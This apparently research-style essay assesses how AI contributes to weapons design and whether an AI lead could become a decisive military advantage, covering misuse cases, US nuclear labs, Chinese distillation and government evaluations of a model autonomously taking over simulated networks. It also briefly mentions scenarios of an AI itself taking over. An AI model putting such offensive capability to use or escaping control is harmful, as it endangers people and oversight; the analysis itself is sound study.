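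The two remaining cases supported weapons work indirectly. The Russian buyer used Claude to find suppliers, compare prices and write letters. The Chinese intelligence writer tried to identify a particular microwave-generating device and its maker, so that engineers could copy or counter the weapon that used it.

In these cases Claude did the work of software engineers, technical writers, reviewers and a purchasing clerk. It did not supply rocket motors, circuit boards or test sites. Anthropic says the users in the four development cases already had expertise in, and access to, the hardware they were writing software for.

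Six cases cannot show how common such work is. Anthropic chose the most notable examples from the users it caught, and it cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Outsiders cannot check the conversations. None of these users had access to Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos class, so the best models may be able to contribute more than these cases suggest.

### American nuclear weapons laboratories

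Governments have test ranges, factories and secret data that these users mostly lacked. The best-documented government work is at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three American laboratories that design and engineer nuclear weapons. They have relied on computers for decades. In 2019, Lawrence Livermore formed a project called Vidya to bring together its machine-learning research, partly to make the design process more efficient. Herbert Lin, who researches international security at Stanford, describes AI as "just another way of doing computers" in Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

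General-purpose models arrived more recently. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, on the Venado supercomputer. Venado is on a classified network that serves all three laboratories. Researchers could use a frontier model on secret work without sending data to OpenAI.

Three months later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. According to American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), the department published its first list of goals in February 2026. Scientific American counts seven of the 26 as directly concerned with nuclear weapons and national security. Three of those seven deal with outside threats, such as smuggled nuclear material. The other four concern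 the American arsenal:

- Digitising eight decades of records from nuclear tests and experiments, many of which exist only on paper or film, so that AI can use them.
- Planning and steering experiments at overbooked facilities so that each one yields more information.
- Connecting the organisations that design weapons with those that build them, so that they can improve a design and its manufacture together.
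- Automating safety analyses and work plans, with the aim of cutting the time spent on planning and documents by more than half.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* promises "a revolution in weapons design and production". But the delays it describes come mostly from slow handovers, paperwork and a shortage of test facilities. If the department is right about the causes, an AI system that sped up paperwork and experiments would help more than one that was very good at designing weapons.

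More than fifteen federal agencies produced a later edition, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, which adds a challenge called "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems". By October 2026 Genesis had 297 projects across all fields, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The lists and the project count show what the government wants and how much it has started, but not whether AI has made any weapon better.

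Genesis has one public result in weapons engineering, a cone-shaped test vehicle called Aires Tide. It measures the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. Engineers connected an AI model to their simulation software and gave it requirements, such as a structure that would hold the payload in place without overheating. Sandia's Daniel Turner explains in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the model ran simulations, compared the results and produced a range of options. A 3D printer then made the body in less than a week. In May 2026 the laboratories dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet.

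The official figures for the time saved differ somewhat. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which oversees the laboratories, says that development was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* says that researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months instead of the usual two years or so, which is nearly five times faster. The figures may cover different parts of the work.

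Neither figure separates the effect of AI from that of 3D printing. According to the bottleneck formula, faster computer work alone could have cut the schedule from two years to five months only if that work had originally taken up at least 79 per cent of the time. Faster manufacturing probably accounts for much of the gain. Turner says that ordinary manufacturing "would take us forever", and that getting laboratories in different places to share design files was harder than the engineering.

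Aires Tide also avoided the slowest parts of a weapons programme. It did not have to pass the certification that a warhead needs, and Sandia describes it as a concept demonstrator, not meant for production. A fall from a balloon also puts far less stress on a vehicle than re-entry from space. Aires Tide may be most useful for testing other weapons. If the laboratories can build such vehicles in weeks, they can run more flight tests, which would ease a bottleneck that better design software cannot remove.

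Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, writes in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that Genesis will help improve warhead designs, discover materials and speed up production. He wants nuclear weapons beyond those already planned, soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions. But he accepts that thermonuclear warheads take years to develop and that no single invention is likely to change this.

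Livermore has gone further in letting AI control the search for a design, though in fusion research rather than on a warhead. Its scientists use powerful lasers to cause nuclear fusion in small capsules of fuel, in experiments that serve both energy research and the study of nuclear weapons. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that sets up, runs and analyses simulations of these experiments. Schill's *Optimization of multiphysics at extreme conditions with differentiable codes and agent-driven simulations* reports that the agents adjusted the shape of a simulated capsule until it reached ignition, the point at which the fusion reaction sustains itself.

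The agents reached ignition only in simulation. Simulations of fusion can be wrong in ways that only an experiment reveals, so firing the laser at a capsule the agents designed would be a much better test. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) says in its annual report that a team from the three weapons laboratories is using the system to speed up the design of fusion targets.

### Evidence from China and Russia

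The public evidence about China mostly concerns military uses of AI other than weapons design. In July 2026 the news agency Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) recounts that Chinese military researchers were using the outputs of American models to train their own. This technique, called distillation, gives them smaller models that they can run on their own computers.

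In one of the papers, researchers at a Chinese military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive military software, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, researchers used a small Anthropic model to create training data for monitoring social media. Two other military institutions used distillation to fit image-recognition models onto drones and other equipment with limited computing power. Reuters does not say that the original models in those two studies were American.

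None of these examples shows AI designing a weapon. The drone studies put AI inside weapons, and the others concern software maintenance and surveillance. Sunny Cheung, who analysed more than 60 of the papers for Jamestown, believes Chinese military scientists want to capture how Western models reason as well as the answers they give. If they succeed, engineers might one day use the resulting models to design weapons, but Cheung describes uses in surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. A later Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

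Reuters' examples don't include the institutes that design China's fighters and missiles. Those institutes have good reasons to keep their methods secret, so their absence is weak evidence about whether they use AI. The anti-torpedo case in Anthropic's report is a more direct sign that someone in the Chinese defence industry sees AI as useful for weapons development. However, the user mainly produced a specification and a proposal, and Anthropic could not identify the organisation behind them.

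Evidence from Russia is even weaker. One of Anthropic's two Russian cases involved freelancers with unverified claims of state funding, and the other involved a procurement buyer. Neither case shows a state design team using AI to develop a weapon.

AI may have helped Russia more by making it easier to steal designs. The same Anthropic report describes hackers who used AI at every stage of their operations, and whose methods and targets resembled those of Russian state espionage. They stole the full software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. A stolen design that already works may be more useful to a country at war than a promising new one from an AI model.

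### Has AI produced a new class of weapon?

AI is not publicly known to have produced a new class of weapon. Guided rockets, attack drones, anti-torpedo systems and nuclear test vehicles all existed before the AI models used in these projects. So far, AI has contributed software, documents and improved shapes for parts. On the three levels of novelty used earlier, these contributions count as better components and, for the Russian swarm, an attempt at a new system.

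Public evidence can show that AI has reached a certain level in weapons design, but a secret programme might have gone further. Governments have hidden important weapons for years. The American F-117 stealth aircraft, for example, first flew in 1981, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988. Williams writes that when AI models run on the laboratories' classified computers, only the US government can see what they produce.

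It is also too early to expect a major new weapon. Los Alamos announced its first frontier model on a classified supercomputer in August 2025. Major American programmes take more than twelve years on average to deliver their first capability. At that pace, one that started that month would deliver after August 2037, while one that met the Pentagon's faster five-year target would finish in 2030. Few weapons are therefore likely to be finished by the end of 2026 whether the enthusiasts or the sceptics are right, so their absence is weak evidence for either side.

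When a new weapon appears, it may be hard to tell how much AI mattered. Almost every modern weapon depends on computer simulation, yet few people would say computers invented it. A weapon would owe its existence to AI only if engineers could not have designed it without AI, or would have needed many more years. Aires Tide does not meet that standard, because Sandia says engineers could have built such a vehicle in about two years with existing methods.

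A weapon based on a material or physical effect that AI had discovered would be stronger evidence that AI was changing weapons design. Anthropic expects models to contribute more to military research and says they might in future upset the balance between states in fields such as undersea and space warfare. It plans to develop tests that would give early warning of this. A large and lasting cut in development times would also be good evidence, even without a new class of weapon, but GAO expects development times for the Pentagon's major programmes to get longer.

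## Could a lead in AI become a decisive military advantage?

A state with better AI than its rivals could probably design better weapons. To gain a decisive advantage, it would also have to build them in large numbers before its rivals caught up, and use them without suffering unbearable retaliation. Leads in AI have so far lasted weeks or months, while major weapons take years to build. A state doesn't need factories to use a lead in finding software flaws. One company gained a marked lead in that field in April 2026, but there is no public sign that any state drew a lasting advantage from it.

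### What makes an advantage decisive

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that holds "across all levers of power" and lasts indefinitely. Under this strict definition, a navy that could win every battle for five years would not have such an advantage, nor would a country that dominated conventional war for a century while its rivals could still destroy its cities.

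The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into the debate about AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to take over the world, and thought the answer depended largely on how fast AI improved. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within days, the first project might finish before the second had begun. If the change took decades, several projects would probably advance side by side. The winner in Bostrom's account could be a company, a government or the AI itself.

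Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead in AI could become a decisive military advantage in the rivalry between the United States and China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as saying that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI began to improve itself rapidly, and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. He imagined superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. But he hoped the United States would never have to fight. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology.

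*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two kinds of military advantage that AI could bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most disputes while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. It might come from next-generation drones or from a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, for instance with sensors that could locate every missile submarine. Only a strategic monopoly meets Patell and Guest's definition. But subnuclear dominance could still decide who controls a disputed island or a neighbouring country, so part of the worry would remain even if nuclear deterrence survived AI.

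### The argument at its strongest

The argument begins with AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the number of human experts no longer limits progress. If computer chips or electricity run short, AI helps design better chips and build them faster. This step assumes that AI can do all of this work, including deciding which ideas are worth pursuing.

A small lead in AI can become a large one if automated research speeds up progress. If AI capability, however it is measured, doubles every twelve months, a leader three months ahead has systems about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead makes them eight times as capable.

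The rival is still only three months behind. If it follows the same path, it reaches every level three months after the leader, no matter how steep the path becomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a school of thought that expects rivals never to catch up, which implicitly assumes that something irreversible happens within those three months. For rivals never to catch up, the leader needs more than a head start. It could have many more chips, keep its methods secret, or use the three months to stop the rival's programme.

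The leader then uses its AI to do decades of military research in a few years. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that superintelligence would speed up all future military innovation, and so should not be seen as just one more weapon. This makes the argument harder to answer, because a rival that found a defence against one new weapon would soon face another. But it assumes that weapons research can mostly proceed without slow experiments. According to the bottleneck formula, even a few slow stages would cancel most of the speedup.

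After that, the leader has to build the weapons in quantity, which requires factories to expand almost as fast as designs improve. It also has to disarm its rivals without suffering much harm itself, which requires the weapons to work the first time, with no chance to test them on those rivals beforehand. Patell and Guest point out that the harm from retaliation would have to fall below a disastrous level, and that this requires a set of technical conditions to be met at once. Nuclear retaliation is the hardest kind to prevent.

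Finally, the leader has to keep its advantage, probably by using threats or force to shut down every other advanced AI programme. It must also stay in control of its own AI and hold together politically. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that a state that won the race might not stay internally stable.

The argument relies on many assumptions, but they are linked, because a sufficiently capable AI would make every step easier, from running experiments to organising factories. Someone who expects such an AI soon can reasonably find the whole argument plausible, while someone who expects gradual improvement will doubt nearly all of it.

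The evidence on the first step is mixed. AI companies have reported both real acceleration and persistent limits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that when they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers rejected the papers without hesitation. Such results go out of date quickly, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

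### Prepared defences

*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025) argues that a country whose AI planned better than any general would still often lose, because armies at war learn to be unpredictable. A defender who can guard only one of two river crossings and picks by coin toss will be at the right one half the time, however clever the attacker is.

Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, perhaps the most famous case of one great power outwitting others. The German plan worked, but French and British commanders could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI might have identified it as the best option available, but it would still have been a gamble. On the modern battlefield, defenders also spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time, so an attacker may suffer heavy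 losses even on the easiest route through their defences.

This is a good argument that superior planning would not be decisive with the weapons both sides already have, but it is weaker if one side has superior weapons. The coin toss protects the defender only while the attacker cannot see which crossing has troops on it, and new sensors might reveal this. People are also bad at behaving randomly. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, worries in the OpenAI paper that enemies could find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

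Pruet and colleagues describe another way that better planning alone might give one side an advantage. Some moves look good for several steps before they turn out to be mistakes. An army might, for example, shift its supply lines to exploit an opening and then find that it cannot shift them back. A side that can see eight steps ahead can set such traps for a side that can see only five. Its options would then increase in jumps, as it became able to plan beyond the number of steps that common traps take to play out.

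Weisiger accepts that a transparent battlefield or overwhelming drone swarms could remove the usual advantages of defence. He expects defenders to find counters, as both armies in Ukraine have done with jamming and with nets hung against drones. Whether counters would restore those advantages depends on how long they take to develop. A net over a road is quick to put up, but a new way of hiding a submarine might take decades, and by then a leading country with very fast weapons research might have newer weapons.

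He also doubts that military victory would bring political control. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite ample firepower. Occupied people who suspected that every friendly message came from an AI might resist even harder. This is a strong objection to the idea that a lead in AI could bring world domination in the ordinary sense. It is weaker if the leader in AI has a narrower aim, such as preventing rivals from running large data centres or building certain weapons, because that would not require governing anyone.

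### Armies and organisations that change slowly

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compares an armed force that cannot assimilate AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) makes a similar point about competition with China. It cites estimates that Chinese open models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, and calls this lead "effectively meaningless" for war because armed forces need years to absorb AI.

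Some of the obstacles are ordinary. Most military AI works only with a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's contract gives the Pentagon access to its models through the cloud, so troops cannot build them into equipment used in the field. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most AI programmes get stuck between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. AI for weapons design should be easier to absorb than AI that soldiers use, because a design team in a laboratory far from the front has a good connection and time to check the results. But armies would still have to absorb the weapons it helps design.

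A government may not control its country's lead in AI. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, under a $200 million contract. Talks with the Pentagon then broke down because the company would not let the military use its models to spy on Americans en masse or to run fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, something it had previously done only to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. The Cipher Brief contrasts this with China, which it believes can make its technology companies work for the military immediately. That probably overstates China's advantage, since ordering companies to cooperate does not train crews or produce good data.

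Kapoor and colleagues argue more generally that human and organisational change, more than progress in AI itself, will set the pace at which society is transformed. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Their view still allows for large effects. The earlier essay it grew from, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and both transformed war, though over decades.

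They also partly answer their own objection. They write that finding a bottleneck is only the start of the analysis, and that the next step is to ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by testing some drugs in simulation. A defence ministry could likewise rewrite its purchasing rules or accept more risk in testing. Governments at war have often done so, and one that believed a rival was months from a decisive weapon might act as if it were already at war.

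Slow adoption weakens the claim that a lead of a few months must be decisive, but it does not show that the military balance will remain stable. If one country reorganises its military around AI and another does not, the gap in their military power could become much larger than the gap between their models, and it could favour the country with the slightly worse model. Estes warns that a three-month lead can disappear if the other side is better at putting AI to use.

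A related objection is that a lead in AI may be uneven. In the ChinaTalk interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* (2026), Danzig says that AI is "spiky", meaning that it advances quickly in some skills and slowly in others, and that its progress is a continuous revolution that has already begun. A leader might then be far ahead in writing code but barely ahead in making new alloys. Pruet and colleagues also take this possibility seriously, but they observe that models have so far tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, the first developer to cross one important threshold will probably be the first to cross many.

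### Factories and stockpiles

Even with perfect designs, the leader in AI would still have to manufacture its weapons. Weisiger argues that any system giving one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, and that little equipment survives for long in a war between equals. The leader would need to replace its best weapons constantly, so its rate of production would limit the advantage they gave.

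Aschenbrenner's imagined missile shield shows the scale of the problem. A thousand interceptors for each of 500 enemy missiles would total half a million. A factory complex that made 1,000 a year would have to double its output nine times to make that many in a year. If output doubled annually, that would take nine years, ample time for a rival to notice the construction and build more missiles or different ones.

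Aschenbrenner's reply is an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. If output doubled every three months, nine doublings would take a little over two years. Nobody has shown anything close to this in heavy industry, where mines, power stations and machine tools all have to expand together. It isn't physically impossible, though, and very capable AI would make it more likely.

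The manufacturing limit also matters less for weapons that are effective in small numbers. One network of sensors in the right strait might be enough to track a rival's submarines. The limit hardly matters for software, which needs no factory, so cyber operations are the closest thing to a real test of the argument.

### The case of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* (Goldstein, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) summarises what the company reported. The model had found thousands of "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers, and 99 per cent of them were still undefended at the time of the announcement. One was in a 27-year-old operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic engineers with no security training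 could ask for a way into a program in the evening and have working attack code by morning.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed an exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI also had the model try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack from reconnaissance to full control that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts and was the first model to do so.

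The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, such as a military command system.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to a few dozen organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software first. A private company thus chose to give the lead mainly to defenders.

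British agencies responded by urging organisations to install updates and strengthen basic security. In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Washington and Beijing would agree a protocol to keep the most powerful models from non-state groups. He said China was willing to talk "because we are in the lead". After the stronger Mythos 5 appeared in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using it and another model, Fable 5. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models within hours for every customer, including Americans.

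OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was completing the same simulated attack within weeks of the announcement, although reports at the time had put OpenAI about six months behind. The table combines results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI's other tests, and a joint assessment with its American counterpart, CAISI (2026).

| Model | Developer | Date | Complete takeovers in ten attempts |
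|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Anthropic | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Anthropic | May 2026 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | June 2026 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 1 |

Ten attempts are too few to be sure that a model with six successes is better than one with three. The comparison between the American and Chinese models is more reliable because other measures show the same result. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. In a separate test of 41 known browser flaws, the best American models turned about half into attacks that gave full control of the program, and Kimi K3 did so with none. Three months after Mythos Preview, a Chinese model could do what had made Mythos Preview famous,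 but only occasionally.

Tests differ on how far Chinese models trail the frontier in cyber tasks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms had found GLM-5.2 roughly equal to leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. One firm suggested that Z.ai had trained it on the outputs of American models, but this is unproven. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used a broader set of tasks and put the leading open-weight models, both Chinese, four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reported that in October the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months.

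AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about two to three times as long. This is a real advantage, but much smaller than the one *Superintelligence Strategy* describes when it compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

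By the end of the year, other developers had caught up with the leading models of the spring and early summer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this Chinese model, released in October and free to download from November, matched the June version of Mythos on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model could break the hardest network, which gives some support to Weisiger's view that preparation makes even a very capable attacker less effective. Anthropic had meanwhile moved on to better models and kept its lead of several months, but others soon matched each particular ability.

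No state has publicly shown a lasting advantage from a lead in AI. No country lost its power grid or military communications to Mythos, and Bessent's extra leverage in talks with China depended on a lead that had to be renewed every few months. But defenders did not repair everything in the time they had. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a flood of critical flaws that came to light in what people called "Black October" and cites reports that emergency security teams were under strain. Secret gains are also possible. An intelligence agency that used AI to get into a foreign network in April might still have access in December, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

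### From software to physical weapons

In one respect, cyber operations should favour the leader in AI more than any other field does. Anthropic's model could attack a network on the day it was finished, so a lead of several months was long compared with the time needed to use it. With physical weapons, such a lead is short compared with the time needed to build them. If two equally industrialised countries each need five years to build a new undersea sensor, and one gets the necessary AI six months earlier, it will have the sensor to itself for about six months. To keep that monopoly longer, it would need better factories, test ranges or materials, or a rival that was slow to react.

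In other respects, software makes it easier for followers to catch up. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a country that obtains the design of a new submarine still has to build a shipyard. The victims of a software attack can also repair the flaw, sometimes within days, while a navy whose submarines have suddenly become detectable might have to keep using them for thirty years. A physical advantage would take longer to arrive than a digital one, but it could last much longer. Therefore, although the Mythos case is good evidence of how quickly AI abilities spread, it is poor evidence of how long a weapon built with them would remain exclusive.

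Anthropic also announced what it had, so its rivals knew at once what was possible and software makers knew they had to hurry. A government with a similar lead in weapons design would have every reason to keep it secret. Its rivals might not realise they were behind, and they could not train their own models on the outputs of a system they had never been able to use.

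## Who else would get the new weapons, and how soon?

Other major powers would probably have the AI model behind a new weapon within months. Copying the weapon itself could take years, and some countries would never manage to build it in quantity. How long a lead lasted would therefore depend mainly on how hard the weapon was to make. Small states and armed groups would gain most from weapons that need little more than commercial parts and good software, though large states could still make far more of them.

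### Three earlier leads

The British battleship HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every older battleship second-rate, including those in Britain's own fleet, the largest in the world. Britain's monopoly lasted less than three years. Germany's first comparable ship, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, and the United States followed in early 1910. Several navies had already been considering similar designs. Congress had authorised the American ships in March 1905, seven months before work on Dreadnought began, so they were not copies.

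Britain lost its monopoly on dreadnoughts but kept its superiority. Its shipyards worked quickly, while Germany also had to pay for a large army and for widening the Kiel Canal to fit its bigger ships, a project that wasn't finished until 1914. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, Britain had 28 dreadnoughts and Germany had 16.

The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. A month before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most probable date was mid-1953. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given Moscow the design, and Soviet engineers copied it closely, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judges that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any espionage, so the stolen design saved perhaps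 two or three years.

The United States got less from its nuclear monopoly than one might expect. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, nuclear weapons spread slowly. More than eighty years after the first explosion, only nine countries have them.

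The American lead in precision-guided weapons lasted longest. In the 1991 war against Iraq, American aircraft hit individual bunkers and bridges with guided bombs, although these bombs made up less than a tenth of the munitions dropped. Rivals already knew about guided bombs, because American forces had used laser-guided ones in Vietnam. But they lacked the satellites, the stealth aircraft, the intelligence to find targets, and crews practised in using all of these together. For more than two decades, no other country could wage a comparable air campaign.

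This lead eroded largely because of civilian technology. Satellite receivers, cameras and small motors became cheap enough for almost anyone to build a weapon that hits its target. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq and briefly cut the kingdom's oil output by about half. Washington blamed Iran. In the Foreign Affairs essay *Losing the War of the Future*, Scharre (2026) argues that the United States will have no comparable lead in drones and AI, the technologies now transforming war.

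### What decides who can adopt a weapon

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such differences in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his theory, adopting a military innovation takes money and organisational change. The amount of money depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational change can be substantial, because an armed force may have to recruit different people, train them differently or give up its idea of its main job. Old organisations, and those that rarely experiment, find such changes hardest.

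Dreadnoughts were very expensive but fitted the way navies already worked, so rich navies adopted them within a few years. Aircraft carriers required money and a new kind of navy, with pilots, deck crews and admirals who accepted that aircraft would do most of the fighting. Few countries have operated large ones well. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but a group has to change how it recruits and fights. Horowitz found that long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it, while many newer ones did.

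States that cannot adopt an innovation can ally with a state that has it or look for a way to counter it. For example, a country that feared for its submarines would not need sensors as good as its rival's if it could find and cut the rival's cables.

AI reduces the cost of engineering a weapon, but that is only part of the weapon's total cost, and AI does little to reduce the demands the weapon places on the organisation that uses it. An AI-designed drone that infantry can learn to fly in a few weeks could spread almost as easily as a new rifle. A network of undersea sensors would spread more slowly, much as aircraft carriers have, because its owner would also need cable ships, analysts and a navy organised to act on what the sensors detect.

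Even cheap weapons can be hard for a rich military to adopt. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks to AI adoption in the American armed forces. Drones cost little by the Pentagon's standards, so a shortage of money can hardly be the main obstacle. A younger or more desperate force might adopt the same drone much faster, as Ukraine's did.

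### How fast the AI models spread

The simplest way to measure a lead in AI is to count how long others take to match it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The count grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

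Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects further measurements, including two for particular skills.

| What the test measured | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
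| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | About 3 months |

The gaps in cyber skills and furniture assembly are roughly twice as wide as the general gap. They may be a better guide to weapons work, which involves writing code and understanding how physical parts fit together, but two tests are weak evidence. All the figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a government with access to those could have a longer lead than these figures indicate.

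Distillation helps explain why followers stay so close. Anthropic reports that seven Chinese laboratories have run unauthorised campaigns to collect Claude's answers as training data. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and collected nearly three million exchanges a day.

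The US government makes a stronger claim. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies and say that distillation is the core of their strategy and that Beijing probably knows about it. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried by AsiaOne, also describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

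It is harder to say how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic and the American agencies have reasons to present Chinese models as derivative, and the number of exchanges does not show how much a model learned from them. Still, the companies would be unlikely to go to such lengths for data that did not help. Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation passes on general reasoning. A distilled model can gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either subject, and the original model's safeguards do not carry over.

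A developer that sells access to its best model therefore helps its rivals catch up. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. A state that kept its best model secret would also be protected from distillation, though rivals could still steal the model or develop their own.

### The computing gap

Two countries with equally good models may not be able to use them to the same extent. Automated design can involve running thousands of simulations and many copies of a model at once, which takes a lot of computing power, and China has much less of it than the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much electricity its computers could use, based on the size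 and number of the cooling units. They inferred from Huawei's sales which chips it probably contained.

They estimate that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a wide uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far ahead until at least 2028. The gap in chip production is even wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by their performance and find that Nvidia's output provides roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei's. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up.

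A gap in computing power could turn a short lead in AI models into a much longer lead in weapons designs. Suppose the leader's automated search for a new hull takes one month at Colossus 2. A rival gets an equally good model three months after the leader started, but has only a fourteenth of the computing power. Its search takes fourteen months and ends in month 17, sixteen months after the leader's.

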